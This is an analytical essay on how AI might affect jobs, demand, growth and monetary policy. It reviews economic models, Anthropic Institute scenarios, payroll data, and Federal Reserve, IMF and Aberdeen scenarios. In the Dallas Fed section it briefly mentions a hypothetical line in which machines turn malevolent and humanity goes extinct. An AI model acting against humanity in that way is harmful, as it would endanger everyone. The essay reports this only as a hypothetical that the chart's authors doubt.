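In *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, argues that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found it had no effect on firms' choices because they defined it as a constant, which can't affect those choices. He thinks a secure income would let people retrain, start a business or wait for a better job, so they would recover more of their lost pay. He also thinks they would spend more on things made by people, which the model can't represent because its products are all identical.

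Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their result isn't a verdict on every kind of basic income, but Santens offers little evidence that one would raise displaced workers' later earnings. He cites research showing that Alaska's annual dividend had no effect on total employment. This suggests that the dividend doesn't discourage work, but it doesn't show that people found better-paid jobs. He also points out that a laid-off worker with a basic income is still a customer. But she would have received the same payment while employed, so losing her job reduces her spending by as much as it would without a basic income.

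The tax would be hard to administer because the government would have to know which tasks AI had taken over. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and audits of what companies buy. They also warn that a tax in only one country could push automation abroad. Bill Gates proposed a "token tax" on AI computing in 2026, according to the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026). Computing would be easier to measure than automated tasks, but without exemptions the tax would also fall on AI that helps employees without replacing them.

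### Lower prices without lower output

Press coverage claimed much more than the paper shows. The London Economic's *Economists publish mathematical proof that AI will destroy the economy* (2026) highlighted a warning about "boundless productivity and zero demand". Neither author works in an economics department, and their equations don't produce zero demand. Sales in the example would fall only from 120 to 85, even if all five firms automated every task.

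Real output doesn't fall in the basic version. AI and people produce the same amount per task, and firms sell everything they make, so weaker spending only lowers the price. The lower price benefits customers whose incomes don't depend on the industry. If each task produces one unit, the 70 that outside customers spend at each firm buys 58 units before automation and 73 after firms automate 70 percent of their tasks.

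Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe excessive automation as a pure loss because owners and workers both become poorer, but they leave out these customers' gains. Much of the sales revenue firms lose is a transfer to people who now pay less. The model's best joint automation rate is therefore best for the owners, but may not be best for society.

Automation can still be wasteful. If the laid-off worker's next job produces only 0.3, replacing her with AI that costs 0.3 saves society nothing, and the adjustment cost is a net loss. The firm automates anyway because it compares the AI's cost with her wage of 1, which is far above what she could produce elsewhere. This is a better argument against the automation in the example than the lost sales, but it depends on wages failing to adjust.

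The paper includes an extension in which wages do fall. If the wage dropped to 0.8, the five firms would automate about 44 percent of their tasks, though 22 percent would be best for them jointly. If it fell to 0.3, automation would stop because it would no longer save anything. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rightly consider that a poor solution, since workers would then earn no more than the cost of the AI that could replace them.

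### Where the money goes

The basic model also leaves out most of the spending that automation creates. When five firms automate 63 percent of their tasks, each pays 37 to its remaining workers, 19 to AI suppliers and 20 in adjustment costs. In the model, none of the money spent on AI or adjustment returns to the industry as sales. If adjustment costs are payments to other people, and those people and the AI suppliers spent half of that money in the industry, as workers do, about 19 would return, replacing most of the 22 in lost sales.

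Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider spending by the firms' owners. If owners spent 20 percent of their profits in the industry, the share of tasks automated would fall only from 63 to 62 percent, because each firm would still receive only a fifth of the spending its own profits fund. The paper also considers new firms entering the industry, which can widen the gap by adding competitors.

*The AI Layoff Trap* argues that its single-industry model understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. But a model of the whole economy would also include investment, spending by AI suppliers and a central bank, all of which could offset the lost sales. The economy-wide demand shortfall that Imas models requires all of these to fall short, and a single-industry model can't show whether they would.

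### Whether displaced workers recover

The result depends most on the assumption that automation reduces workers' total income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas support this assumption with research showing that people who lose their jobs suffer large, lasting pay losses. That evidence is about displaced workers, but firms' sales depend on everyone's pay. Total wages can grow as other people take new jobs that pay more, even if a former telephone operator never regains her old salary.

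According to *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap” That Harms Both Workers*, a Boston University press release about the paper, AI may learn newly created jobs faster than displaced workers can move into them. That would block the main way employment recovered from earlier automation, but the paper doesn't test this conjecture about future AI.

The paper proposes testing for its mechanism by checking whether profits fall while firms cut costs through mass layoffs. Customer support, software services and the back offices of banks would be good places to look. Falling profits alone would be weak evidence, because a firm can also lose money when a rival adopts the technology first. Stronger evidence would be profits falling across a whole industry, including at the firms that automated early, while customers who had lost their jobs bought less. Layoffs aren't yet large enough for this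 to be detectable, and Boston University describes the finding as "a structural vulnerability rather than an active crisis".

### The same externality in a whole economy

Fornaro and Wolf's model has the same externality, and they call its result a "paradox of productivity". Firms automate to sell more, but together they reduce the spending that all of them depend on. If the central bank doesn't respond, a slump follows, but the losses are uneven. With the numbers they use, AI cuts the cost of newly automated tasks by about 23 percent, so the firms that adopt it sell about 21 percent more, while the others sell 7 to 8 percent less.

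In the same model, a central bank that keeps everyone employed turns the slump into a boom, which weakens the claim that only a tax on automation can solve the problem. Monetary policy wouldn't make firms take their rivals' sales into account, but it could replace the missing demand, at least until interest rates reached their floor.

The idea that one firm's payroll supports another firm's sales is much older. Economists used it in "big push" models to explain why poor countries might fail to industrialize. In the best-known version, which Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published in 1989, a factory may lose money if it opens alone, because most of its workers' spending goes to other producers. If many factories open together, each factory's workers buy the others' products, and all the factories can profit.

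*The AI Layoff Trap* has firms destroying well-paid jobs, whereas in the big push models they fail to create them. One of the big push models depends on factories paying more than farms, much as *The AI Layoff Trap* depends on the jobs that AI takes paying more than the ones displaced workers find next. If displaced workers move into better jobs instead, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model becomes a kind of big push problem, and the right policy is to subsidize automation.

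### A case for slower automation without lost customers

Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a different reason to tax automation, one that doesn't require a shortage of customers. In their model, displaced workers need time to move to new occupations and can't borrow much in the meantime. Suppose a worker's income drops from 100 to 60 for three years and then rises to 110. She could keep her spending fairly steady by borrowing against her later income, but if she can't borrow, she may have to cut her spending by 40 percent when each dollar matters most to her.

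Firms compare the cost of automating now with their later savings using market interest rates, but a worker who can't borrow would give up much more future income for a dollar today than those rates imply. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that firms automate too quickly and that a government should slow them down if it can't fix the borrowing problem directly.

Earlier arguments for taxing robots mostly assumed a government that wanted to redistribute income. Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing automation makes the economy more efficient even if the government has no such aim. In their calculations, the best policy raises welfare by 4 percent, and slowing automation still brings important gains when social insurance is generous. The tax would be temporary because, after about forty years, the displaced workers would have found new jobs or retired, and younger people could have trained for occupations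 less likely to be automated.

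## Unemployment between 2026 and 2030: the Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026, unemployment also rises because displaced workers need time to change occupations. In the most extreme of the paper's three scenarios, US unemployment reaches 11.9 percent by the start of 2030, higher than in Citrini's memo. But GDP is growing by 15 percent a year at that point, whereas in the memo the same kind of job losses cause a recession.

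The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, leads the institute, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Korinek and colleagues write that the views are their own, but Anthropic sells the technology they study and supplied some of their data. Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, commented on a draft. In *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can try their own assumptions, Anthropic lists criticisms it hasn't dealt with yet. Some reviewers doubted that the occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, and others thought the most modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

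Korinek and colleagues don't present the scenarios as predictions and give them no probabilities.

### From AI use to GDP

The model divides US workers into two groups. About 62 percent have cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest have other jobs, from construction to personal care. The model leaves out progress in robotics, so AI directly affects only cognitive work.

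By the paper's estimate, AI can take on 14 percent of all work in mid-2026, and people use it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. The 14 percent comes from a measure of how people use Anthropic's own AI, Claude, at work, which the company explains in *Labor market impacts*. The tenth is a rough judgment based on Census Bureau surveys of companies. The scenarios differ in what happens after mid-2026.

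| Assumptions for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can take on | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work, compared with no AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated tasks | 50 | 25 | 0 |

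The 30 percent in the extreme scenario equals almost half of today's cognitive work. Anthropic thinks this would probably require AI that improves itself.

The first part of the model turns these assumptions into output. For the substantial scenario, Hulten's theorem gives

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx 0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 \approx 0.032$$

Here 0.6 is the labor share, 0.30 and 0.40 come from the first two rows of the table, and 0.45 is the logarithm of the productivity gain. TFP therefore rises by about 3 percent. Acemoglu used the same method with much lower estimates of what AI can do and got 0.66 percent.

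GDP rises by 8.3 percent, mostly because companies add machines. When AI takes over a task, companies spend the money on computing equipment instead of wages. This raises the return on capital and attracts investment, so the capital stock is 14 percent larger than it would have been without AI, or 56 percent larger in the extreme scenario.

The second part of the model covers research, which gets about 4 percent of GDP. A richer economy therefore does more research, but even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI, because ideas are hard to find and take years to add up. New ideas also don't improve AI in the model, since any self-improvement by AI is already part of the assumptions in the table. This is why growth doesn't explode as it can in the model that Korinek wrote with Davidson. Anthropic reports that more than one reviewer thought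 the new model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technical progress.

### The three scenarios in 2030

The third part, job search, determines how many people are out of work. The table shows the combined results for the start of 2030. The GDP and wage figures in rows 1, 3, 4 and 5 are differences from an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
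| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

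Even the substantial scenario would be unusual. Growth would exceed the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, and the labor share would fall almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn about the same as they would without AI, because they get a smaller share of a larger economy. Owners of capital receive the entire gain, and their income is 81 percent higher.

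### Why unemployment rises during a boom

As AI takes over tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers. In the extreme scenario, these workers' pay would have to fall by about 42 percent for all of them to stay employed. Employers in the model cut pay gradually, closing half of the remaining gap between current pay and that lower level each year, and lay off the people they don't want to employ at the current wage.

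Meanwhile, other occupations are hiring, because cheaper cognitive work raises demand for what they do. For example, Anthropic says faster designs and permits could lead to more construction projects. But a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. Between 2010 and 2019, only 19 percent of people who found work after losing a cognitive job moved to a non-cognitive one. From such figures, Korinek and colleagues estimate that looking for a job outside one's own group of occupations is only 17 percent as effective as looking inside it.

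They lower this figure to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because managers and professionals change groups less often than sales and office workers do, and because switching is probably harder when many people try it at once. The reasons are sensible, but the exact numbers are guesses, since AI hasn't yet displaced enough people to measure them.

Of every 100 people in the labor force, about 60 have cognitive jobs at the start. In the extreme scenario, about 13 of those jobs disappear by 2030 and other occupations add about 5, so about 8 more people are unemployed.

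The model gives everyone in a group the same wage, so someone who switches from accounting to plumbing earns about 50 percent more than the accountants who kept their jobs. In Citrini's memo, by contrast, displaced professionals earn far less and lower pay in their new occupations. Korinek and colleagues cite research that found displaced workers typically earn 10 to 20 percent less in their next job, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation. The model therefore understates the harm to individuals and probably overstates workers' total income.

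Cognitive workers as a group still lose 31 percent of their pay. Transfers of around 9 percent of GDP, about what Social Security and Medicare cost together, would make up that loss and leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. Korinek and colleagues point out that technological change has never led to transfers on that scale.

In the model, everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected most displaced workers to leave the labor force instead.

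### Slower wage cuts and scarcer capital

Nobody knows how quickly employers would cut cognitive pay, so Korinek and colleagues ran the extreme scenario at several speeds.

| Part of the pay gap closed each year | Cognitive wage | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, at once | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% | +36.6% |
| Half (main version) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% | +32.4% |
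| A quarter | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% | +30.5% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% | +29.2% |

Cognitive workers lose either pay or jobs. Which one they lose makes little difference to GDP. Even with 15 percent unemployment, GDP is only about 5 percent smaller than it would be if pay were fully flexible.

The supply of capital matters more for output and the average wage. In the main version, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rent it earns. If it grows by only 1 percent for the same rise, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher than without AI, instead of 32 percent. The average wage is then 9 percent lower than without AI, instead of 10 percent higher, because workers lose tasks and don't get plentiful machines to work with.

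Korinek and colleagues chose the higher number because companies can build data centers within a year or two and raise money for them around the world. They acknowledge that it exceeds what five years of saving at historical rates would allow. Without AI, GDP in 2030 would be about $33.5 trillion and the capital stock 3.5 times that, or $117 trillion. The extreme scenario adds 56 percent to that stock, or about $66 trillion, nearly all of it in three and a half years. That is roughly half of everything the country would produce in that time, on top of normal investment, and around ten times the estimates Wray cites for worldwide spending on data centers from 2026 to 2030.

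Some of the money could come from abroad, but nothing in the model ensures that enough savings exist. The version with scarcer capital, in which the average wage falls, is therefore easier to believe, though it also needs about $39 trillion.

### Why spending cannot pull output down

Korinek and colleagues state that their model "cannot generate the negative feedback in which disruption depresses demand". In the model, firms sell everything they produce, and a laid-off worker's reduced spending doesn't cost anyone else their job. The model also has no recessions or financial crises, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) notes.

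Suppose output in the toy economy from the first section would be 100 without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. In the extreme scenario, output is about 132. Workers still receive 60, while owners receive 73. At the spending rates used in that section, consumption rises only from 62 to 69, so firms can sell the rest only if investment rises from 38 to about 64. If investment stayed at 38 and the labor share still fell to 45 percent, output would settle near 79, a fifth below its level without AI.

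But investment booms in the extreme scenario. An extra $66 trillion of capital would take far more saving than the owners' higher incomes provide, so interest rates would probably rise. This shortage of savings is the opposite of the problem Citrini describes. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, demand weakens only later, once companies have installed the machines and investment slows. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios stop in 2030, which may be too early to include that phase.

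Korinek and colleagues mention a combination closer to Citrini's story, but only in a footnote. AI becomes as capable and widespread as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers as often as in the extreme one and creates no new tasks for them, while capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers lose income worth 4.3 percent of GDP. Protecting cognitive workers from any loss would take 84 percent of the economy's gain. At the toy economy's spending rates, households would consume less than they would without AI, even though the economy could produce more. Moderately capable AI could therefore pose a greater risk to demand than AI in the extreme scenario.

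The extreme scenario is bad for cognitive workers, but output is still higher than it would be without AI in every version that Korinek and colleagues report. Unemployment could also rise above 11.9 percent, because the model leaves out the fall in demand that comes with a real slump. In a slump, restaurants and builders would lose customers and lay people off too, whereas in the model those jobs become better paid. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centers, which would have the opposite effect, and several reviewers asked Anthropic to make that omission clearer.

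### What Americans expect AI to do

To see which scenario fits public opinion, Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also predicted how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation.

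The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40 percent of what it could do, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to manage the hardest task, making a Nobel-level discovery, by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would.

Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model. The median results were GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP gains ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

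The survey included no questions about GDP or unemployment, so these results don't show that Americans forecast such a boom. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions needed for the model. For everything the survey didn't cover, such as the supply of capital, Korinek and colleagues used the substantial scenario's values, which pulled the results toward that scenario.

Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks also imply a much higher figure than their answers about their own work. The task answers imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, but the median answer for their own working hours was 27 percent, which would be lower than even the modest scenario's share.

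### The labor market up to late 2026

All three scenarios start from the same economy in mid-2026, and almost all the differences between them appear after 2027. A calm labor market in 2026 therefore fits the extreme scenario as well as the modest one.

In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the paper, published an assessment of the US labor market. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why*, he saw no significant effect from AI. Unemployment was 4.2 percent, and it had not risen faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. McCrory also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

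McCrory's comparison is good evidence that AI had not caused mass layoffs by mid-2026. It is less informative about people who never got hired, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never worked doesn't count toward any occupation's unemployment.

McCrory did note weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, and payroll records show it more clearly. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP payroll data on millions of US workers through June 2026. They also found no widespread job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the gap for the young had been widening since the researchers first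 reported it in August 2025.

The 19 percent is a gap in employment between two groups, not the share of young people out of work. It can widen while everyone has a job, because someone who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. But unemployment among new graduates has also risen, by 1.6 points in three years to 5.6 percent in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, which thinks AI may be partly responsible.

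It is difficult to separate AI's effect on employment from other causes. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that occupations exposed to AI may also differ from others in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, how well the work can be done remotely, and how much they depend on immigrants or suffer from tariffs. A non-AI explanation would also have to account for why older workers in the same occupations have been spared. Reduced hiring could produce that pattern, because it hurts people at the start of their careers most.

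A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US also points to a lack of hiring. By the report's count, the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers say employers never hired these missing workers. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

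This fits the direction of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, in which cognitive jobs shrink and others grow. But the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had changed how they worked. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The end of the boom can explain a return to the old trend better than a fall below it, but higher interest rates could explain both.

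The 1.5 million is also a shortfall from a trend, not a count of people without work. If all 1.5 million were unemployed, they would account for almost a full percentage point of the unemployment rate. Unemployment was low in the summer, so many of them probably had other jobs or had left the labor force. The report defines white-collar work much more narrowly than the Anthropic Institute defines its cognitive group, which has roughly 100 million workers. The missing jobs amount to 4.5 percent of expected employment in the report's white-collar group but only about 1.5 percent in the Institute's cognitive group.

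Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how quickly AI was improving and spreading. Even then, overall unemployment may be a poor guide, because it rises only to 4.6 percent by 2030 in the substantial scenario, and ordinary fluctuations could easily hide an increase that small. GDP growth above 5 percent would be much easier to notice, as would a widening gap between cognitive workers' pay and everyone else's.

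## Central banks and international bodies: what official scenarios include

In June 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of the US central bank, published a chart of possible American living standards up to 2050. In one scenario they grow slightly faster than in the past, in another they rise toward infinity, and in a third they fall to zero because humanity has died out. Federal Reserve officials and staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have since described cases in between. In their scenarios, successful AI raises output even when it puts many people out of work, and the economy weakens mainly when AI falls short of expectations.

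### The Dallas Fed's chart

Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, begin with the steadiness of past growth. US GDP per person has risen by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers. The scenario they find most reasonable adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. That is the low end of a range estimated by economists at Goldman Sachs, which has a median of 1.5 points and a high of 3.

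Wynne and Derr estimate that the boost would be worth only a few thousand dollars per person in 2050. It would make output per person about 3 percent higher than on the old trend, compared with about 16 percent under Goldman's median.

The other two lines show a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the economy rapidly and unpredictably. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. In the other, the machines turn malevolent and people go extinct. Wynne and Derr see little evidence for either.

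The chart circulated widely among investors and policy experts, according to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that neither extreme line rests on a model. Wynne and Derr do label both lines hypothetical, and some of the growth models described earlier produce infinite output by a fixed date.

A bigger weakness is that the chart has no line for outcomes between modest growth and extinction. Its historical part includes the Great Depression, so large falls in output have a precedent. If AI caused a permanent 10 percent loss of output, it would change living standards in 2050 about three times as much as the 0.3-point boost.

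### The Federal Reserve's scenarios

Citing the Dallas article, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that predictions about AI range from utopian to apocalyptic. His own three scenarios are less extreme.

In Barr's first scenario, AI spreads gradually, productivity grows about as fast as in the late 1990s or faster, and most displaced workers retrain or find other jobs. The second is a "jobless boom", in which AI replaces many professionals, layoffs rise sharply, and a large share of the population becomes essentially unemployable. Barr still expects "unprecedented economic growth" in this case, and treats how to share the gains as the main problem.

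In the third scenario, AI stops improving, perhaps for lack of electricity, training data or capital. Barr cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. If demand for AI falls short, some of that debt could go bad, as railroad debt did in the 1890s and telecommunications debt in the early 2000s. He concludes that in this scenario the main risk is to the financial sector rather than the labor market.

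That division leaves out the case in Citrini's memo, where AI works and borrowers default as a result. A bank that prepared only for Barr's third scenario would watch its loans to data centers but might overlook the mortgages of well-paid professionals.

Federal Reserve Chairman Kevin Warsh outlined similar scenarios at a conference in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. He called them illustrations, not forecasts, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the best case, growth stays above its long-run average and the economy remains close to full employment. In the second, growth is also above average, but automation pushes unemployment above the level consistent with full employment.

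The economy slows down only in Warsh's third case. After heavy investment and large gains in share prices, investors lower their expectations and shares fall, which leads to "a more notable rise in unemployment", as Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. Warsh therefore seems to expect AI to cause more unemployment by disappointing investors than by replacing workers.

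Federal Reserve staff have begun to evaluate such scenarios. They are also preparing for attacks on critical infrastructure by people using AI, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026). Lower interest rates can't repair a power grid, so after such an attack the central bank could only help keep payments and lending going.

Warsh has also set up a task force on productivity and jobs, led by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Charles Jones of the Anthropic Institute, and Asha Sharma of Microsoft. All three have financial ties to the AI industry, according to the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026). Those ties are a reason for outsiders to check which downsides the task force studies, though they don't invalidate the leaders' advice.

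### The IMF's "runaway diffusion"

In early 2026, the IMF warned that growth relied too heavily on optimism about AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. Its "more severe" scenario that April was about war, not AI, with damage to energy infrastructure cutting global growth to around 2 percent in 2026 and pushing inflation above 6 percent by 2027 (CGTN, 2026). In July, the main downside risks were renewed conflict and a fall in asset prices, according to Portugal Global's *Global Economy in Crosscurrents of War and Technology*.

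IMF staff considered successful AI separately, at a workshop in December 2025 that they organized with Korinek's research group at the University of Virginia. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshop. About fifty IMF staff and outside experts assumed that by the early 2030s AI could do a wide range of mental and physical work. They then discussed what would happen over five years if businesses adopted it slowly, or if there was a "runaway diffusion" with few obstacles. The conclusions are those of the participants and the staff who wrote them up, not the IMF's official view.

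The runaway scenario contains most of the links in Citrini's chain. People lose their jobs and spend less, and more of them default on their loans. Banks that have lent heavily to consumers take losses and lend less. Share prices and debt may also have risen too far in anticipation of profits from AI.

Yet participants expected output to rise, and by more than with slow adoption, because higher productivity and investment would outweigh the fall in consumption. They assumed that governments would leave their policies unchanged, so the expected rise doesn't depend on a rescue program.

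That could happen, as the toy economy showed, but only if investment rises enough. Barhoumi and colleagues give no figures for consumption, investment or defaults in the scenario, so readers can't check whether it would. They conclude that prices could rise or fall because supply expands while households spend less, but they don't apply the same doubt to output. Elsewhere, they suggest that governments may need to support incomes "to preserve aggregate demand" if automation spreads across many industries at once, so at least some of them thought a shortage of spending was possible.

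### What a central bank can do

A central bank has the right tools for a slump caused by disappointing AI. Investment and share prices fall, spending weakens and inflation drops, so the bank can cut interest rates without choosing between jobs and stable prices. It can also lend to sound institutions that have run short of cash.

The second tool, emergency lending, may not reach all the firms that need it. Central banks normally lend to banks, but private credit funds and insurers carry much of the risk in Citrini's scenario. Barhoumi and colleagues suggest that emergency lending may have to cover the most important of these firms. They add that the firms would then need closer supervision, because expecting a rescue encourages risky lending.

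Successful AI is harder to deal with. If displaced accountants can't do the jobs that builders are offering, lower interest rates mostly increase demand for builders. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026), another Federal Reserve governor, warns that the Fed might be unable to reduce this kind of unemployment without raising inflation. She thinks education and workforce policies may suit the problem better.

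Inflation could help a little to keep cognitive workers employed by lowering their real wages. Three extra percentage points of inflation a year until 2030 would lower those wages by about 10 percent. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, keeping all cognitive workers employed would require a 42 percent cut.

Raphael Bostic, then head of the Atlanta Fed, likewise said that elected officials should respond first to lasting job losses, with unemployment benefits and retraining, according to Hoodline's *Atlanta Fed Chief's Stark AI Warning* (2026). But Barhoumi and colleagues expect rapid automation to shrink wage tax revenue just as more people need that support. If investors expect very fast growth, interest rates could also rise before the growth arrives, which would make government debt more expensive.

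### Whether AI justifies lower interest rates

Before his November speech, Warsh argued that AI would make the economy more efficient, so it could grow faster without causing inflation and the Federal Reserve might be able to lower interest rates.

If, for example, wages rise by 4 percent a year and productivity by 1.5 percent, the labor cost of each unit of output rises by about 2.5 percent. If AI lifts productivity growth to 2.5 percent before wages catch up, that cost rises by only about 1.5 percent, which reduces the pressure on prices.

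Barr reaches the opposite conclusion because he looks at saving and investment. Companies borrow to buy AI equipment, while households that expect higher pay save less. Both raise the natural rate of interest. If that rate rises from 1 to 2 percent and the central bank keeps its rate unchanged, its policy stimulates the economy more. Barr had already raised his estimate of the natural rate slightly because of higher productivity. Building data centers can also raise prices in the short run, including the price of electricity.

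His point about households depends on who gets the gains. People who expect AI to raise their wages may save less, but those who expect to lose their jobs to it have good reason to save more.

Cook thinks the natural rate may currently be higher than before the pandemic because of investment in data centers and chips. She thinks it could fall later, once the productivity gains have arrived or if a larger share of income goes to well-off consumers. Fornaro and Wolf's model has the same sequence. This is the closest that any of these officials comes to describing a demand shortfall, but Cook doesn't say that the rate could fall too far for the Federal Reserve to match.

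Late 2026 looks more like the first phase. Rugaber reports that inflation accelerated in October, that many of Warsh's colleagues blame data center construction for faster price increases, and that many of them supported further rate increases. Levin (2026) similarly writes in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* that AI is adding to inflation now, while the lower inflation Warsh expects from it is a long-run bet.

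### Misreading a rise in unemployment

Even when the economy is running at full capacity, some people are unemployed because they are between jobs or lack the right skills. Federal Reserve officials put this natural rate of unemployment at about 4.2 percent in early 2026. Central banks try to reduce unemployment when it is above the natural rate, but nobody can observe that rate directly. Barr warns that it could be hard to tell in real time whether AI has raised the natural rate or the economy is in an ordinary slump.

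Suppose a central bank cuts its interest rate by one percentage point for each point of unemployment above the natural level, and unemployment has risen from 4 to 7 percent.

| | Natural level is still 4% | Natural level has risen to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank believes 4% and cuts by 3 points | Correct | Rate 2 points too low, inflation rises |
| Bank believes 6% and cuts by 1 point | Rate 2 points too high, slump continues | Correct |

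After months of headlines about AI taking jobs, a central bank could easily mistake a slump for a rise in the natural level of unemployment. That view could later appear correct, because people who stay unemployed for a long time lose skills and contacts, which raises the natural level. If the bank instead mistakes a real rise for a slump and cuts rates too far, it can raise them later, though with some economic harm. If it cuts too late in a slump, it may reach the lower bound on interest rates before spending recovers.

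Inflation would normally reveal the mistake, because it falls when spending is too weak. AI makes this signal less reliable, because prices can fall when production becomes cheaper, or rise when data centers need scarce electricity, whatever is happening to overall spending. Barhoumi and colleagues also expect unemployment to become a less reliable guide to spare capacity as machines do more of the work.

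Occupations that AI can't yet do might be a better guide. Their pay rises in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, whereas a demand shortfall would reduce employment in those occupations too. If builders are losing their jobs as well as office workers, a higher natural level of unemployment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Aberdeen's "AI eats all the jobs"

The British fund manager Aberdeen Investments included this misreading in a scenario of its own. *Fog of war*, written around March 2026 when conflict with Iran was disrupting oil markets, lists possible paths for the world economy over three years, including two downside scenarios caused by AI.

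| | "AI and capex collapse" | "AI eats all the jobs" |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | AI spending and technology shares collapse, private credit defaults surge | AI replaces many kinds of service workers |
| US unemployment | Rises by 2 points | Rises to 10% |
| US GDP | Falls 1.5% over three quarters | Contracts, by an unstated amount |
| Federal Reserve | Cuts rates sharply | Reacts late, then cuts to zero |
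| Probability | 15% | 5% |

Citrini inspired the second scenario, but Aberdeen tried to make the economics more coherent. AI replaces service workers and unemployment rises. Central banks hesitate to cut rates, perhaps because they think the natural level of unemployment has gone up. By the time they have cut rates to zero, the economy is in a liquidity trap. Governments collect less income tax, and owners of capital don't spend their higher incomes on new things that would create jobs.

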